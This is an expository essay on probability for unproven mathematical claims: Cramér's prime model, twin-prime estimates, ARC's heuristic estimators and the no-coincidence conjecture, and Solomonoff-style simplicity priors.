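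Still, m† has the advantage that its probabilities don't change when we add an unrelated property or sentence to the language. Suppose we also allow each number to be "red" or not, and learn nothing about which numbers are red. There are now four kinds of number instead of two, and under m*, giving equal weight to every way of dividing the numbers among the four kinds lowers the probability that 9 is "odd" from 5/6 to 3/4. It is hard to see why having the word "red" available should matter. Adding a related sentence can change probabilities under m†, though, as in the example of U, where the probability moves from 1/2 to 2/3.

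A defender can also point out that any unequal weighting favours some patterns over others, so the reasoner needs grounds for her choice. This is fair, but it applies to the equal weighting too, which favours labellings with no pattern because there are so many of them. Whether that is reasonable depends on the property in question. For some questions about primes, assuming independence is a very good working default.

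## Heuristic arguments that assume independence

Steiner's robot treats claims as independent only because it has run out of proofs, whereas number theorists assume independence on purpose because it often gives good estimates. They multiply the probabilities of two facts about numbers as if the facts were unrelated, then look for ways in which they are related and correct the estimate for each relation they find.

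These arguments usually start from the prime number theorem. By this theorem, about one in ln n of the numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, this is about one in 14. Yuan calls 1/ln n a reasonable guess for the probability that a large number n is prime, for someone who has not yet tried dividing n by anything. In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér used the same probability in a random model of the primes, which puts each number n above 2 into a set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. If a statement is very likely to hold for such a set, mathematicians take this as a reason to expect it to hold for the primes.

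### Twin primes below one million

In Cramér's model, the probability that n and n + 2 are both prime is 1/ln n times 1/ln(n + 2). Adding up these probabilities for every n below a million gives about 6,250 pairs, almost a quarter fewer than the true count of 8,169. The shorter formula N/(ln N)² gives only 5,239, because it assumes primes are as rare throughout the range as they are near a million.

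The model falls short because it ignores divisibility. If n is an odd prime, then n + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Division by 3 works the other way. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. But n and n + 2 both avoid it only if n leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3, so the estimate should be multiplied by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p the same reasoning gives the factor

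(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

| Structure taken into account | Factor | Estimated number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,490 |
| Also by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Also by 5 | 15/16 | 8,780 |
| Also by 7 | 35/36 | 8,540 |
| Also by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,250 |

All the factors together multiply the first estimate by about 1.32. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in the 1920s that anything this correction leaves out becomes negligible for large enough numbers. The final estimate is about 80 pairs too high, an error of 1 per cent. If twin primes occurred at random, the count would typically vary by about 90, so an error of this size is not evidence of further structure.

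No one has proved that the estimate stays accurate, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes. If we also assume that different values of n are independent, the model gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1, because the expected number of pairs grows without limit.

### How far mathematicians trust the assumption

Yuan mentions a more sophisticated case, the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics. They concern the class group, a finite group that measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system larger than the integers. In the 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra proposed that, for number systems built by adding the square root of a negative integer, the part of the class group belonging to an odd prime behaves like a random group, with each possible group weighted in inverse proportion to its number of symmetries. The model predicts that the size of the class group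 is divisible by 3 in about 44 per cent of these number systems, rather than the 33 per cent one might guess.

The most systematic study of such reasoning comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn that they had no formal standard for "convincing", and so no protection against their own bias.

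Arguments from independence can also fail completely. The only pair n and n + 1 that are both prime is 2 and 3, since one of the two numbers is always even, but Cramér's model again predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance variation around an estimate. For example, the uncorrected model expects about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and the actual count of four should not be shocking. The other is the possibility that someone will notice a relation that changes the whole estimate. The model's probabilities cover only chance, so even a probability of 1 is open to revision.

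A less obvious failure concerns the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers. If being a cube and being a sum of two cubes were unrelated properties, we would expect about three solutions among numbers up to a million, and infinitely many in all. A search up to a million finds none. Under the independence assumption, the probability of finding none is about 5 per cent, which is suspicious but not decisive. The assumption fails because an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

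For fourth powers, assuming independence gave a better prediction than checking cases. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fourth power is the sum of three others. The independence argument predicts infinitely many counterexamples, but very sparse ones. Nobody found one for two centuries, and anyone relying on the checked cases would have become steadily more confident that Euler was right. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. In the smallest counterexample, the three fourth powers sum to 422,481⁴.

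### What a heuristic estimator does

In all these examples a mathematician had to judge which facts to treat as independent and which relations to correct for. Christiano and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could do this by fixed rules. They compare such an algorithm with a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Until it receives a valid proof, a proof checker gives no indication of whether the statement is true.

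A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression X, which may be hard to calculate, and a set of arguments about X written in a formal language. It returns a number, which is its best estimate of X given those arguments. If X is defined as 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the estimate is the statement's probability. The estimator must return a number even when it has no arguments. It doesn't search for arguments itself, so the quality of its estimates is limited by the arguments people give it.

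Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- **Constants:** the estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity:** the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs:** anyone who can prove that X is at least 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
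- **Irrelevant arguments:** an argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- **Order and repetition:** presenting the same arguments in another order, or twice, makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence:** if the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They could not say precisely when an argument is irrelevant, or when a set of arguments gives no reason to think two quantities are related. Mathematicians make these judgements informally.

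A small example shows how a newly noticed correlation should change an estimate. A Boolean circuit is a fixed sequence of operations such as "and" and "or" on inputs that are each 0 or 1. Suppose we want to know how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. We first learn that it does so only when ten intermediate values are all 1, and that each of them is 1 half the time. If we know of no relation between the ten, we estimate (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. We then learn that two of the ten are almost always equal, so we count them as roughly one value and double the estimate to about 1/512. This is still a guess, since the other eight may be related in ways nobody has pointed out.

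The best candidate that Christiano and colleagues could construct works through a calculation step by step. It keeps track of averages and of those correlations that the arguments mention, and sets all other correlations to zero. This can produce impossible answers. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose also that X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, as do Y and Z, and that nobody has calculated the correlation r between X and Z. Then

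average of (X − 2Y + Z)² = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2r = −1.2 + 2r

With r set to zero, the estimate is −1.2, but the average of a square cannot be negative. The mistake is to presume that X and Z are unrelated when both follow Y closely. Applying maximum entropy to the known correlations would instead set r to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and give a more sensible estimate of 0.42. The paper shows that this repair works for correlations between pairs, though it requires more computation. It reports no known efficient repair for relations among larger groups of quantities, and no known estimator that has all six properties.

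### The search for a better estimator

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, looked for a further requirement that might narrow the search. Their principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They illustrate it by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before any of the twenty digits is calculated, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. When all twenty are known, the sum is 78.

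Before it is given the proof about the first digit, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average. If it expected 91, its current estimate should already be 91. The 2024 paper calls this property iterated estimation. A stronger property, error orthogonality, also requires the estimator to expect no correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimates of others, when those estimates use only arguments it has already considered.

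Both properties concern what the estimator believes about its own output, and this makes them less useful than they look. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for questions about the estimator itself, without improving its other guesses at all. So the authors tried a more objective version, in which the errors must average out to zero over a specified collection of similar problems. They tested it on two problems and ran into trouble with both:

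- For the expected product of several correlated random quantities, they proved that calculating such an estimate by a linear formula is #P-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle, which computer scientists think no fast algorithm can do.
- For the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries, they could calculate an estimate with the required average accuracy. But it was sometimes negative for matrices whose entries were all positive, where the permanent must be positive.

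They concluded that the objective version was unlikely to succeed, which left the principle without a satisfactory formal statement.

Another line of work concerns whether the arguments a heuristic estimator needs always exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect someone to be able to explain why. A heuristic estimator depends on something like this being true. If a claim could be true by luck, against enormous odds, the estimator might give it a probability near 0 forever, because there would be no argument for raising it.

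The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. For a circuit that turns 3n-bit strings into 3n-bit strings, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would produce such an output with probability 1/2^n. The probability that none of them does is about e^(−2^n), which is roughly 1 in 10^445 for n = 10. Some circuits, such as the one that flips every bit, have the property for an obvious reason.

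According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits no advice does. The advice serves as the reason, although it need not look like an explanation.

The center has not proved the conjecture. If 99 per cent were replaced by 100 per cent, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that every puzzle with no solution has a short, easily checked proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think that is false. The center believes its weaker version, but suspects that it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025,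 shows that with one further assumption a weakened form of the conjecture would imply much stronger ones, but it gives no evidence for any of them.

The conjecture does not cover every surprising fact. Jacob Hilton, one of the center's researchers, points out that ten bits are enough to describe about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true, even if there is no special reason for any of them.

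The center wants these methods to estimate how often a neural network will behave dangerously, including in ways too rare to show up in tests. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it adopted a more concrete goal: predicting a network's outputs from its internal workings at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. A later account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes an algorithm that does this more efficiently than sampling for a simple type of network, on average over random settings of the network's weights. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights, and an estimator needs information about that structure. According to the same account, the center does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of that kind.

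### The three test questions

An estimator that has the argument about divisibility by 2 and 5 gives 1/4 for the digit question, as Steiner's robot does. A further argument changes this very slightly. Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes leaving remainder 3 on division by 4 are a little more common than those leaving remainder 1. The later heuristic explanation is that primes and their powers, taken together, are spread evenly, so primes are slightly scarcer wherever the squares of primes fall. Squares of primes above 5 end only in 1 or 9, so primes should end in 3 or 7 slightly more often. Near thirty trillion the effect is smaller than one part in a million, but it shows that an argument can change an estimate without being a proof.

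The difference from proof-only reasoning is much larger for the twin primes. Until Steiner's robot has proved something about how common primes are, the most even distribution over labellings gives each number a probability of 1/2 of being prime, which implies about 250,000 twin pairs below a million. A heuristic estimator could instead accept an informal argument that n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it. Treating divisibility by each prime p as an independent event with probability 1/p implies that the proportion of primes near n is close to 1/ln n.

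Heuristic estimators and learning-style methods give different answers to the next-case question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* considers the task of estimating an average score over the numbers below 2^30, about a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check a thousand random numbers and every one scores +1. Generalising from the sample gives an average close to 1. The kind of estimator ARC wants starts from 0 and changes only the thousand terms it has calculated, so its estimate is 1,000/2^30, or about one millionth. On this approach, a checked case is never by itself a reason to expect the next one to be similar. If nothing is known about the structure of Q, the probability that 1,001 has it does not change.

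An argument about structure can give a very different answer. Let n have Q if 2n + 2 is the sum of two primes, so that Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every n has Q. For n = 1,001, the sum must be 2,004. Under Cramér's model without corrections, the expected number of ways to write 2,004 as a sum of two primes is about 24, and the probability that there are none is less than one in ten billion. The expected number of ways is higher for larger numbers. The probabilities of failure for all n above 1,000 add up to less than one in a hundred million, so the probability that every n has Q is also very close to 1.

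The thousand checked cases matter here because they rule out failures among small numbers, where the model predicts only a few ways and so gives failure a real chance. Christiano and colleagues describe the same effect for the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴. Their first estimate gives a solution a probability of 2.8 per cent. About half a percentage point of this comes from possible solutions with 6 as the larger of a and b, and checking that there are none lowers the total to 2.3 per cent. If a property's probability does not approach 1 quickly enough as n grows, the universal claim gets a probability of 0, however many cases anyone has checked.

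Christiano and colleagues still count cases as evidence. If twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point, they think one should eventually stop betting on more, whatever the argument from independence predicts. They want to isolate the part of mathematical judgement that works from definitions to consequences, because they think researchers have neglected it. Methods that learn from results, such as logical induction, would not raise the probability of the twin prime conjecture when first given the argument, but they could learn to give such arguments weight after the arguments had made good predictions.

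### Choosing which arguments to present

Since any argument can move the estimate, a person who chooses the arguments may be able to move it wherever she likes. Suppose 500 of a thousand unknown terms are +1 and the other 500 are −1, so that their sum is 0. The estimator starts at 0. If someone proves the values of only the positive terms, the estimate climbs to 500, even though every proof is correct. Steiner's robot has the same weakness, as when nine true theorems lowered its probability for the right digit to 1/512.

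Hearing both sides does not solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 terms equal 2 and 2,000 equal −1, so the sum is again 0. Two debaters take turns revealing a term, one aiming for a high estimate and the other for a low one. After a thousand turns each, the estimate is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000. It returns to 0 only when the second debater has revealed all her remaining terms. Christiano and colleagues show that for some infinite sums the debate drives the estimate to infinity although the true value is finite. They also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, for which well-chosen arguments can move the estimate back and forth between those bounds forever.

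They first reply that the estimate is still a reasonable belief for someone whose arguments were not picked to mislead her. If she suspects they were, she should take this into account, for example by asking why nobody offered a stronger argument. But a heuristic estimator as they define it has no information about where its arguments came from, so she has to make that adjustment herself.

They also reply that the problem seems limited to badly behaved quantities, such as sums whose positive terms alone add up to infinity. For most quantities of interest, they hope to find an argument that keeps the estimate near the right value no matter what other arguments anyone adds. They admit that the whole project would be in question if selected arguments could distort every estimate in the same way.

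The twin primes give this second reply some support. Someone who mentioned only divisibility by 2 would raise the estimate to 12,490, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 6,250. Someone who mentioned every prime except 2 would lower it to about 4,120. Every other selection of these corrections gives an estimate between those two, and an opponent could correct most of the error by pointing out one or two small primes that were left out. No calculation of this kind can exclude a relation between n and n + 2 that has nothing to do with divisibility by small primes and that nobody has noticed yet.

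## Priors over rules, and why they generalise

Steiner's robot gave 9 a 50 per cent chance of being "odd" because all it knew about the definition was a few numbers that satisfied it. Later in the dialogue, in *A basis for pattern-matching in logical uncertainty*, the questioner tells the robot that a number is "odd" if a 14-character test is true of it. He still won't show the robot the test, but it now answers 65.1 per cent.

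Steiner doesn't show how he got this figure, but it is easy to see why the answer should rise, and a small model with four hypotheses gives nearly the same number.

### What fourteen characters rule out

A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, so there are at most 95^14, or about 5 × 10^27, tests of 14 characters, and most of those strings mean nothing. The first thousand numbers have about 10^301 labellings, so for every labelling that a 14-character test can produce, more than 10^273 others can't be produced by any such test. The robot had been giving all the labellings equal weight.

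The labellings that remain include "all numbers" and "the odd numbers", but not "all numbers except" followed by a long list, since twenty arbitrary six-digit exceptions would take 120 characters to write down. A rule with a single exception can be short, though. In Python, the test `n!=9`, which accepts every number except 9, has four characters, while `n%2==1`, which accepts the odd numbers, has six. The robot therefore has to take some rules that exclude 9 seriously, and it shouldn't be anywhere near certain.

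The usual measure of how much description a labelling needs is its Kolmogorov complexity. It refers to a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. The complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program p that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Ray Solomonoff had this idea first, while looking for a general theory of inductive reasoning. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* describes the complexity measure as a by-product of that search. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached it independently in the 1960s.

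A test written in 14 keyboard characters takes about 92 bits. A computer also needs a fixed program to apply the test to 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the complexity of the resulting labelling is at most 92 bits plus the length of that program. The complexity of "odd" may be well below this bound, because someone can write a test in 14 characters when six would do. Very few labellings are this simple, since there are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and so fewer than one in 1,024 of the labellings of a thousand numbers have a complexity below 990.

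### Four hypotheses about "odd"

Suppose the robot considers three rules, "all numbers", "odd numbers" and "odd primes", and gives each a probability of 0.1. It gives the other 0.7 to the hypothesis that someone labelled each number by tossing a fair coin. This last hypothesis stands in for everything the robot cannot describe. It then learns that 3, 5, 7 and 11 are all "odd":

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the four facts | Product | New probability |
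|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.291 |
| Odd numbers | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.291 |
| Odd primes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.291 |
| Fair coin | 0.7 | 1/16 | 0.04375 | 0.127 |

The products add up to 0.34375, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. The number 9 is "odd" under the first two rules, and half the time under the coin. The number 10 is "odd" only under the first rule and half the time under the coin:

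P(9 is "odd") = 0.291 + 0.291 + 0.127/2 = 0.645

P(10 is "odd") = 0.291 + 0.127/2 = 0.355

The weights here are only an illustration, so the closeness to 65.1 per cent is no evidence that Steiner calculated it this way. The robot learns because each confirmed case halves the weight of the coin relative to the rules. Since the rules also apply to numbers the robot has not seen, its probabilities for those numbers change too.

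The robot would learn little about 9 from further odd primes, because all three rules predict them equally well. They can never raise the probability for 9 above 2/3. If the robot instead learns that 4 is not "odd", it discards "all numbers". The probability for 10 falls to about 0.05, and the probability for 9 falls to exactly 1/2, because "odd numbers" and "odd primes" have equal weight and disagree about 9. This was the robot's original probability for 9, but it now gives a 95 per cent probability that 13 is "odd".

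Other starting weights give very different answers on the same four facts:

| All numbers | Odd numbers | Odd primes | Fair coin | P(9) | P(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.645 | 0.355 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.555 | 0.445 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.878 | 0.645 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.355 | 0.209 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third set of weights favours shorter rules most strongly. It makes the robot fairly confident that 10 is "odd", because the simplest rule that fits the evidence is that every number is "odd".

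The answer also depends on how the questioner chose his examples. The calculation assumes that he picked four numbers without regard to the property and then reported on each. xcorr's *Turing machines, the number game, and inference* describes a game from Josh Tenenbaum's doctoral thesis in which the examples are drawn from the set the player has to guess. Each member of a smaller set is more likely to be drawn, so examples that fit both a small set and a larger one favour the small one. Suppose the questioner drew 3, 5, 7 and 11 at random from the "odd" numbers up to 100. There are 24 odd primes, 50 odd numbers and 100 numbers in all, so "odd primes" makes these four draws about 19 times as probable as "odd numbers" does. With the original weights, the probability that 9 is "odd" drops from 0.645 to about 0.06.

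### When "odd" means prime

At the end of Steiner's dialogue, the questioner reveals that he meant "prime". The number 9 is not prime, so the robot had given the wrong answer a probability of 65.1 per cent.

We can measure how much this costs the robot by letting it bet. It starts with $1, and at each number it divides all its money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to its probabilities. The winning stake is doubled, so a robot that always says 50 per cent stays at $1. The robot with four hypotheses has $5.50 after betting on 3, 5, 7 and 11. Its wrong prediction about 9 reduces this to $3.90, which is still more than it started with. It now gives "odd primes" a probability of 0.82.

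The robot makes a more serious mistake if it is next asked about 2, which is prime but not an odd prime. It gives 2 a probability of 0.09, and when 2 turns out to be "odd" its money falls to 70 cents. No rule on its list fits all six facts, so only the coin is left, and the robot will answer 50 per cent to every later question. It can never learn the true rule, which was almost the same as one of its hypotheses but was not on the list.

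The 70 cents is the worst case, however. The fair coin has weight 0.7 in the mixture, so the mixture gives every labelling at least 0.7 times the probability that the coin gives it. Whatever the property is, the robot will always have at least 70 per cent of what the always-50-per-cent robot has. This seems to me a better argument for considering rules at all than any claim that the world is simple, because the possible loss is small and fixed in advance and the possible gain has no limit.

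### A prior over every program

The obvious way to avoid missing the true rule is to include them all. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. In the form that Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives, the universal prior of a string x is

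M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if no shorter initial part of it already prints something starting with x. If we chose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, we would get a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M(x) is the chance that a random program prints something starting with x. Leonid Levin later made the theory rigorous. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) recounts his coding theorem, by which the probability of an output falls exponentially as its complexity rises. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Neth describes a way to correct this technical flaw by rescaling them.

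To predict the next label, the robot divides the prior of the longer string by the prior of the shorter one. The betting argument still applies. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves that if a hypothesis has weight w in a mixture, the mixture's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most log(1/w), on any sequence of any length. The loss on each outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability given to it. For a hypothesis with weight 2^(−30), the excess loss is at most 30 bits, although in the betting game this could leave the robot with about a billionth of its rival's money.

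We can directly bound how often the robot doubts the next case after a perfect record. Let c be the length of a program that prints "true" forever. The labelling in which every number has Q then has a prior of at least 2^(−c). The first failure can happen at only one place, so the prior probabilities of a first failure at 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to at most 1. Dividing each by the probability of the unbroken run before it gives the robot's chance, after that run, that the next case fails. Each run has a probability of at least 2^(−c), so these chances add up to at most 2^c. With c = 10, there can be at most 102,400 numbers at which the robot, after a perfect record, gives the next case a 1 per cent or greater chance of failing.

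So the robot eventually becomes confident, but whether it is confident about 1,001 depends on which programs happen to be short. The universal prior also gives "every number has Q" a probability above zero, and the same thousand cases can raise it. Carnap's m* gives that claim a probability of zero in an unlimited collection.

The universal prior does far too well on the digit question. A short program prints the last digit of each prime in order. After seeing enough of these digits, the robot would give nearly all its weight to programs that agree with this one, and it would predict the last digit of the trillionth prime with near certainty. The ten-second bettor can't do this because she can't run the program in time. Using the formula for M requires knowing what every program prints, so M describes uncertainty about which rule is correct but not about what the rules imply.

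No computer could evaluate M exactly, even given unlimited time. Finding all the programs that print x would require knowing which programs will print nothing further, and Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can determine this. Any computable approximation to M will fail on some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam found in 1963 how to construct such a sequence for any computable method of prediction, by working out at each step which label the method favours and writing down the other one. Even the small robot with four hypotheses has a version of the problem, since it may not know what "odd primes" predicts for a 400-digit number.

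### Information or assumption

The robot can use the length of the test to discard labellings without making anything up, but it still has to decide how to weigh the rest.

In a footnote to the dialogue, Steiner proposes giving equal weight to all valid tests with the right number of characters. This is the maximum entropy principle again, applied to definitions instead of labellings. It favours simple rules because they can be padded to the required length in many ways, while a rule that needs all the characters leaves no room for padding. For example, the Python test `n%2==1 or n<-1` has exactly 14 characters and accepts the same natural numbers as `n%2==1`, since no natural number is below −1. Replacing the final 1 with any digit from 2 to 9 gives another 14-character test that accepts the same numbers.

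Mathematicians have proved a similar result for logical formulas. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues, 2014) studies formulas built from n true-or-false variables and their negations with "and" and "or". The probability that a formula picked at random from all those of a given size computes a particular function approaches a limit above zero as the size grows. For large n, this limit is proportional to 1/n^L, where L is the size of the smallest formula for the function. Doubling n makes the function "x₁", with L = 2, about 4 times less likely, and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂", with L = 7, about 128 times less likely.

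This preference for simple functions depends on how one draws the formulas. *And/or trees* (2015) reports that drawing the formula's shape from another standard family of random trees produces very different probabilities. *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas* finds that many processes that build formulas by combining smaller random ones end up giving equal probability to every function in some set, which can be the set of all functions. A robot that drew its rules uniformly from all functions would be back at 50 per cent. Levin's theorem also extends only partly beyond universal computers. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), complex outputs are rare in many simpler systems too, but some simple outputs are just as rare.

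Steiner adds that people do not choose definitions at random. A mathematician is much more likely to ask about primes than about numbers that leave remainder 3 on division by 7, although the second property has the shorter test. To set its weights properly, the robot would have to guess what kind of definition this questioner would write, and that guess itself requires probabilistic logic.

### The choice of language

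The length of a rule also depends on the language. In plain Python, a short test for whether a number above 1 is prime is `all(n%i for i in range(2,n))`, which has 28 characters. With the mathematics library SymPy loaded, the test can be written as `isprime(n)`, which has ten. So the questioner's trick was fair only if he and the robot had in mind a language in which a test for primality takes 14 characters or fewer.

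Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity reply with the invariance theorem. As *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states it, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

A string's complexities on two machines differ by at most a constant c, because a program written for one machine will run on the other once we add an interpreter of fixed length. For very long strings c hardly matters. But the robot has seen only four labels, and an interpreter can easily be longer than any of the rules the robot is comparing. Sterkenburg points out that for any fixed sequence, we can choose two machines whose complexities for it differ by as much as we like.

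Neth gives an example based on Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". A string of zeros seems simpler than ten zeros followed by ones, and it has a shorter program in Python. But one could build a universal machine on which the second string has the shorter program, and a robot using that machine would expect ones after the tenth zero. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) observe in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives shorter descriptions to whatever the prior favours.

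Averaging over languages does not remove the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over all universal machines and finds that this yields the same class of priors as choosing a single machine. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), which concerns how people represent words such as "all" and "most", argues that the invariance theorem merely moves the arbitrary choice to how the mind encodes the objects it describes.

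Another reply is that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates, because any two universal priors almost surely come to agree in the long run. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to the problem that universal priors can't be computed, which is to use an approximation. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, and then they are not guaranteed ever to agree. A robot that can actually run has to use an approximation, so it can't rely on long-run agreement to make its choice of language harmless. Even where agreement is guaranteed, it may come long after the thousandth case.

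### Does anything require a preference for simple rules?

Every prior over infinitely many rules must, in a sense, favour simple ones. The probabilities of competing rules add up to at most 1, so at most ten rules can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more. If there are only finitely many rules of each length, all but a few of the long ones must therefore be very improbable. *Blunt razor* turns this into a short proof. For any rule with a positive probability, only finitely many rules are simpler and only finitely many are more probable, so only finitely many exceptions to "simpler is more probable" can involve that rule.

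The theorem is much weaker than it sounds. A prior could rank the first billion rules in reverse order of simplicity and still satisfy it. *Against Occam's razor* also notes that the argument works for any numbering of the rules, even one unrelated to complexity. The argument shows that the robot can't stay neutral by weighting all rules equally and has to favour some, but it gives no reason to favour "odd numbers" over a strange rule placed early in the list.

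The past success of simple rules doesn't justify expecting them to keep working without a further assumption, because that inference is itself a generalisation from cases. Ebtekar and colleagues treat a series of learning problems as one large problem, with each solved problem as a settled case. If every possible series has equal weight, the solved problems provide no information about the next one, for the same reason that 3, 5, 7 and 11 gave the first robot no information about 9.

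Their own defence replaces simplicity with accessibility. A reasoner should favour the rules she can specify with a short instruction, using all the languages, libraries and data she has. A robot with SymPy can specify "prime" briefly, so it should give that rule more weight than a robot without it. They prove that, up to a constant that depends on the machine, another program can predict better than a universal prior of this kind only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data that the reasoner lacked.

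This aim seems more reasonable to me than an absolute measure of simplicity, because the robot can't be expected to use a rule it had no way to find. But the proof assumes the reasoner has unlimited time, and a rule that is short to state may take far too long to apply.

Sterkenburg is more sceptical. The guarantees for the universal prior hold because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and they would still hold if the weights had nothing to do with length. So they do not show that simple hypotheses deserve more weight. Every computable method fails on some patterns that another method would learn, and he thinks examining a method's assumptions is more useful than calling it an approximation of an ideal. I think the table of weights for "odd" supports him. The weights in every row but the last allow learning from cases, but the resulting probabilities for 9 span more than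 50 percentage points.

### Are simple sentences more likely to be true?

Rules for "odd" compete with one another because at most one of them gives the correct labelling, but mathematical sentences in general do not compete in this way. Any sentence A has a negation, not-A, which is only one symbol longer, and their probabilities must add up to 1. A reasoner therefore cannot make all complex sentences improbable. If she knows nothing that distinguishes A from not-A, both get 1/2, however long they are.

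Steiner, under his forum name Manfred (2014), makes this point in *Thought experiments on simplicity in logical probability*. A commenter, cousin_it, added that the form of the sentence is what matters. If A joins ten unrelated claims with "and", and each has probability 1/2, then A has probability 1/1,024. Not-A is just as complicated, but it is true if any one of the ten claims is false, so it has probability 1,023/1,024. *Associative and commutative tree representations for Boolean functions* (2013) notes a similar symmetry in its random formulas, where each function is exactly as likely to come up as its negation.

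Simplicity could still matter when sentences are mutually exclusive. In Steiner's first thought experiment, a trusted source says that an extremely complicated sum equals A, B or C, three expressions of different complexity. Suppose A, B and C take 10, 20 and 30 bits to write. Maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/3. Weights that halve with each extra bit give A more than 99.9 per cent. Weights inversely proportional to length give 55, 27 and 18 per cent. Steiner asked which of these is right and found no clear answer.

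Richard Kennaway replied that weights over programs have to fall exponentially. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so their average probability must at least halve, or the total would exceed 1. Steiner answered that this argument doesn't apply when there are only three candidates. I think he is right, so nothing in the problem forces the robot to prefer A.

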